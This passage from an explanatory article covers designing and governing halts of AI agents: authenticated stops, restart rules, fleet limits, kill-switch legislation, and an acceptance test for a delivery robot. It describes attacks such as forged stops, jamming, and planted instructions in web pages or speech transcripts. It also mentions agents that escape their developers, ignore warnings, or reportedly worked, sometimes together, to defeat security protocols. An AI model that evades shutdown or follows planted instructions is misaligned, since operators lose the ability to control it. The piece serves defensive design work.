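Heading back gets the robot out of many dead spots and out of range of a weak jammer. In the worst case, it travels about 63 metres beyond the operators' reach, nearly all of it below walking pace, with its own obstacle detection still working. The same plan would be reckless for a car, which can't safely reverse along a motorway to regain a signal.

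A strong jammer can still stop the robot. But the attacker has to stay nearby with equipment that is illegal in many countries, and if several robots go silent on one street, the operators know where to look. A second link on another frequency helps guard against accidental signal loss, but a jammer close to the robot may block both links.

Software agents allow a neater solution, because they do most of their work through other systems. The operator can issue passwords to those systems that expire after, say, 15 minutes unless the operator's system renews them. To stop the agent, the operator stops renewing them. An attacker who blocks messages to the agent can't keep it running after the passwords expire, but can still halt it by blocking the renewals.

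### Restarting a halted agent

Restarting needs stricter rules than stopping, because a forged restart can put the robot back into real danger. The rules should depend on the cause of the halt.

| Cause of the halt | Who can end it | What they check | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated stop | An operator, with a signed release that names that stop | The reason for stopping has gone | The halt continues, and a supervisor gets an alert after 10 minutes |
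| Bystander's warning | The robot | Its own sensors | The pause ends after 20 seconds |
| Lost contact | The robot's controller | A fresh signed heartbeat | Staff collect the robot after an hour |
| The agent's own doubt | An operator, or evidence that rules out the dissenting model | That whoever raised the doubt couldn't have altered the evidence | A person gets the question after 2 minutes |

An authenticated stop should have no time limit. If it expired on its own, anyone who could cut the operators off would only have to wait for the agent to resume. A bystander's pause needs a time limit, because otherwise a bystander would have as much power to halt the agent as an operator.

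Each release should specify which stop it cancels. Suppose one operator stops the robot because a wheel is loose, and another stops it a minute later because of a street party. When the party ends, releasing the second stop shouldn't also release the first.

Safety standards for machinery also require that resetting an emergency stop must not by itself restart the machine. The reset only permits a restart, and someone must then give a separate command. For an agent, this separate step should include making a new plan. A robot that halted while carrying out "cross now, the light is green" shouldn't resume that plan, because the light may have changed.

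The text that caused the halt can halt the agent again if it stays in the saved history. Deleting it could throw away a true warning, so the designer can instead move the original words to a log that the agent can't read and put a short note in the history, such as "Report of hot motor at 14:02. Operator measured 41°C at 14:10." The note keeps what the agent needs to know and leaves out any wording an attacker chose.

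An agent that summarises its day or writes itself reminders may also have copied the warning into several files, and the web page or sign it came from may still be there. Whoever clears the halt should check all of these, then start the agent once under supervision. If it halts again for the same reason, a person should find out why before anyone restarts it again.

### Limiting how many agents one signal can stop

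In Poland, one broadcast stopped every train that received it. Robots that share a service have the same weakness. Steinberg and Gal think the most scalable version of their attack is a compromised online speech-recognition service, which could put a false warning into the transcripts of a whole fleet at once without passers-by hearing anything.

Recovery also takes longer when more agents halt at once. Suppose a company has 500 robots and ten operators, and releasing a robot takes one operator three minutes. Restarting the whole fleet would take two and a half hours. If one signal can stop at most 20 robots, restarting them takes at most six minutes.

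So the controllers could limit a single operator's stop to one robot or one small area, instead of leaving that limit to a staff manual. The company still needs a way to stop all 500 robots, for example after a bad software update. It could require signatures from two operators at separate consoles for that. As with the voting rules, two approvals through one compromised console would count as only one.

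The extra signature takes time, which matters if all the robots are in danger at once. While waiting for it, the first operator can stop the robots one area at a time, starting with the areas at greatest risk. Warnings in ordinary content should never spread automatically from robot to robot. If one robot hears about a gas leak, the others can check their own surroundings, but a message passed between robots isn't new evidence of a leak.

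### Whether to keep doubt as a second brake

Operators with an authenticated stop could do without induced doubt. The main advantage of induced doubt is that nobody has to prepare it, so an operator can warn a robot about a danger that nobody foresaw, while a button stops only what its designer connected to it. For example, an operator who learns that a customer's address is now a crime scene can tell the robot, which can then drop that delivery and finish the other nine. A plain stop wouldn't allow this.

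Doubt can also stop an agent when the stop button doesn't work. The agent may be running on someone else's computer, or it may be an old one with no controller that checks signatures. Anyone who can write to a source the agent reads can at least try to give it a reason to stop.

The agent can't tell an operator's warning from an attacker's, and it may find reasons to ignore either one. A designer therefore shouldn't count on induced doubt when calculating how safe the system is. If the system is acceptable only because a warning would probably stop the agent, it needs a better way to stop the agent.

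Operators can get most of the advantage with less of the risk by signing their reasons as well as their stop commands. The controller verifies the signature on a message such as "the address on order 12 is a crime scene" and passes it to the model as coming from the operator. The agent then knows that the sender is usually truthful, so it no longer has a reason to leave such messages unread. It may still misjudge the message, so operators also need a plain stop command.

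### Who may order a halt

For a single robot, the company that runs it would normally hold the key to its brake. Governments are now also considering a power to order halts, mainly of large AI models. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that it remains dangerously unclear who would order a halt, what it would shut down and when it would be justified.

Part of the difficulty is that an AI system has no single off switch. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes possible switches at many levels, from chips and buildings to networks and software. Each level has an "intervention owner" who can technically carry out a shutdown and who may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI. The action at any level can be narrow or broad. For example,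 a network operator can block one address or many, and a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole site.

The right shutdown measure depends on the incident. If a criminal is using a commercial model, blocking an account or an address may be enough. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its developer noticing may require several broader measures, controlled by different parties. Feldgoise and colleagues think that whoever issues an order needs to know where the incident originates, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked.

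Cutting the electricity is a poor fallback. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully do it fast enough. Officials might not know where the system was running, and backup generators or batteries might keep it going. On-site power kept data centres running in two recent events when the grid connection failed. If companies didn't act voluntarily, the realistic route would be through the courts. Colgan and colleagues also criticise current proposals for concentrating on who decides on a shutdown and neglecting how to carry it out.

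The most detailed federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill covers systems trained with more than $100 million of computing power if the company earns at least $500 million a year from them. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

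The bill is stronger on making companies obey than on preventing mistakes:

| Question | What the bill provides |
|---|---|
| What justifies an order? | The Secretary determines that a "covered incident" has occurred |
| How far can it go? | Action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, up to shutdown |
| Who checks that the company complied? | The company confirms, then the department audits or inspects |
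| What if the company refuses? | A penalty of up to $20 million a day |
| Can the company appeal? | It has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court |
| Does the order stand in the meantime? | Yes, while the Secretary reconsiders. No answer within five days counts as a refusal |
| When does the order end? | No time limit or restart procedure |
| Who pays for a mistaken order? | No compensation |

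The bill also has no procedure for a company to verify that an order is genuine. With $20 million a day at stake, a company that received a convincing forgery might well shut down before checking it. Companies and the department could solve this with the same kind of signature the delivery robot uses.

An attacker might be able to cause a shutdown without forging an order. A covered incident includes any case, outside structured testing, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. Someone who planted instructions on a web page and got an agent to follow them could arguably create such an incident, which would give grounds for a shutdown. The requirement that action be proportionate would then be the main protection for everyone else who uses the model.

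Lieu presents the response as graduated, with restrictions first and a shutdown only if lesser measures aren't enough, but the text doesn't require officials to try a milder measure before ordering a shutdown. It tells the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and to consider requiring companies to have graduated measures, such as slowing a system down or moving its work to a backup.

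Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September 2026, reviving a kill-switch idea that he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites, as part of its background, AI agents that had worked to defeat companies' security protocols, sometimes together. Newsom didn't require a shutoff in the order but asked experts to consider one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). Five days later he named four advisers (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026).

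The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. Companies would have to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could use this power when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Developers would also have to show that they can shut a model down, and report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. None of this is law yet, but legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly.

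Other federal proposals have followed Lieu and Moran's. McEachran's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) lists the Stop Rogue AI Act of 15 September, under which NIST would develop standards for controlling AI agents, and the AI Emergency Button Act of 24 September. On 19 November three House members published an outline of the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It would include a power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. Bureau of AI points out that the summaries of this outline and of California's plan don't specify what evidence would justify an order. Officials would have to decide under pressure, with whatever information they had.

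The delivery company is probably too small for any of these rules to cover it directly. But if its robots use a large company's model, an order against that model would affect all 500 robots at once. The controller must therefore be able to park a robot without the language model.

### An acceptance test for a delivery robot

Before the robots go into service, the company can test the whole design against pass marks it sets in advance. The marks and results below are invented, and another machine would need different marks.

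| What testers measure | Trials | Pass mark | Example result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from a genuine stop command to standstill, at full speed | 300 | Under 1.5 seconds every time | Slowest 1.4 seconds: pass |
| Forged, altered and replayed stop commands | 300 | None accepted | None: pass |
| True warnings of dangers the sensors can detect | 100 | Robot avoids at least 99 | 100: pass |
| True warnings of dangers the sensors can't detect | 100 | Robot slows and alerts a person at least 99 times | 93: fail |
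| Longest pause a stranger can cause | 20 runs of an hour | No pause over 20 seconds | 20 seconds: pass |
| Total delay a stranger can cause | The same 20 runs | At most 3 minutes an hour | 7 minutes: fail |
| Loss of the radio link or the language model | 100 | Service restored or robot parked within 2 minutes | Slowest 112 seconds: pass |
| Time from an operator's signed release to moving again | 100 | Under 30 seconds | Slowest 22 seconds: pass |
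| Restart with the original warning still in a saved file | 100 | No second halt, and the warning is in the log | None: pass |
| Restart of 20 robots by ten operators | 5 | Under 10 minutes | Slowest 8 minutes: pass |

The pass mark for stopping allows 0.3 seconds for the command to arrive and one second for braking, plus a small margin. If the robot misses at most one true warning in 100 independent trials, that gives about 95% confidence that it heeds more than 95% of warnings like those in the test. Results from an empty car park wouldn't justify the same confidence about a busy street.

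In the runs that measure delay, the tester plays a stranger who may say anything in any language, hold up signs and move between positions, but has no key or jammer. The company should pay the tester more for longer delays. The marks don't cover someone who stands in front of the robot or presses its button. No software can prevent that, though a fast restart limits the time lost after the person leaves.

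Suppose the robot failed the delay test because its software counted pauses but not detours, and the tester kept sending it around the block. Counting detours brings the delay under three minutes, but it also leaves the robot less time to go around a gas leak it can't detect.

Suppose also that all seven missed warnings were in languages that the speech recogniser handled badly. The company could have the robot slow down and alert a person whenever it can't understand someone speaking to it. That should catch most of these warnings, but it would also let a stranger trigger alerts by talking nonsense.

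Each repair makes the other problem slightly worse, so the company has to repeat both sets of trials after making the repairs. The robot passes only if one version of the software meets every mark, so a very short stopping time can't make up for warnings the robot ignores.
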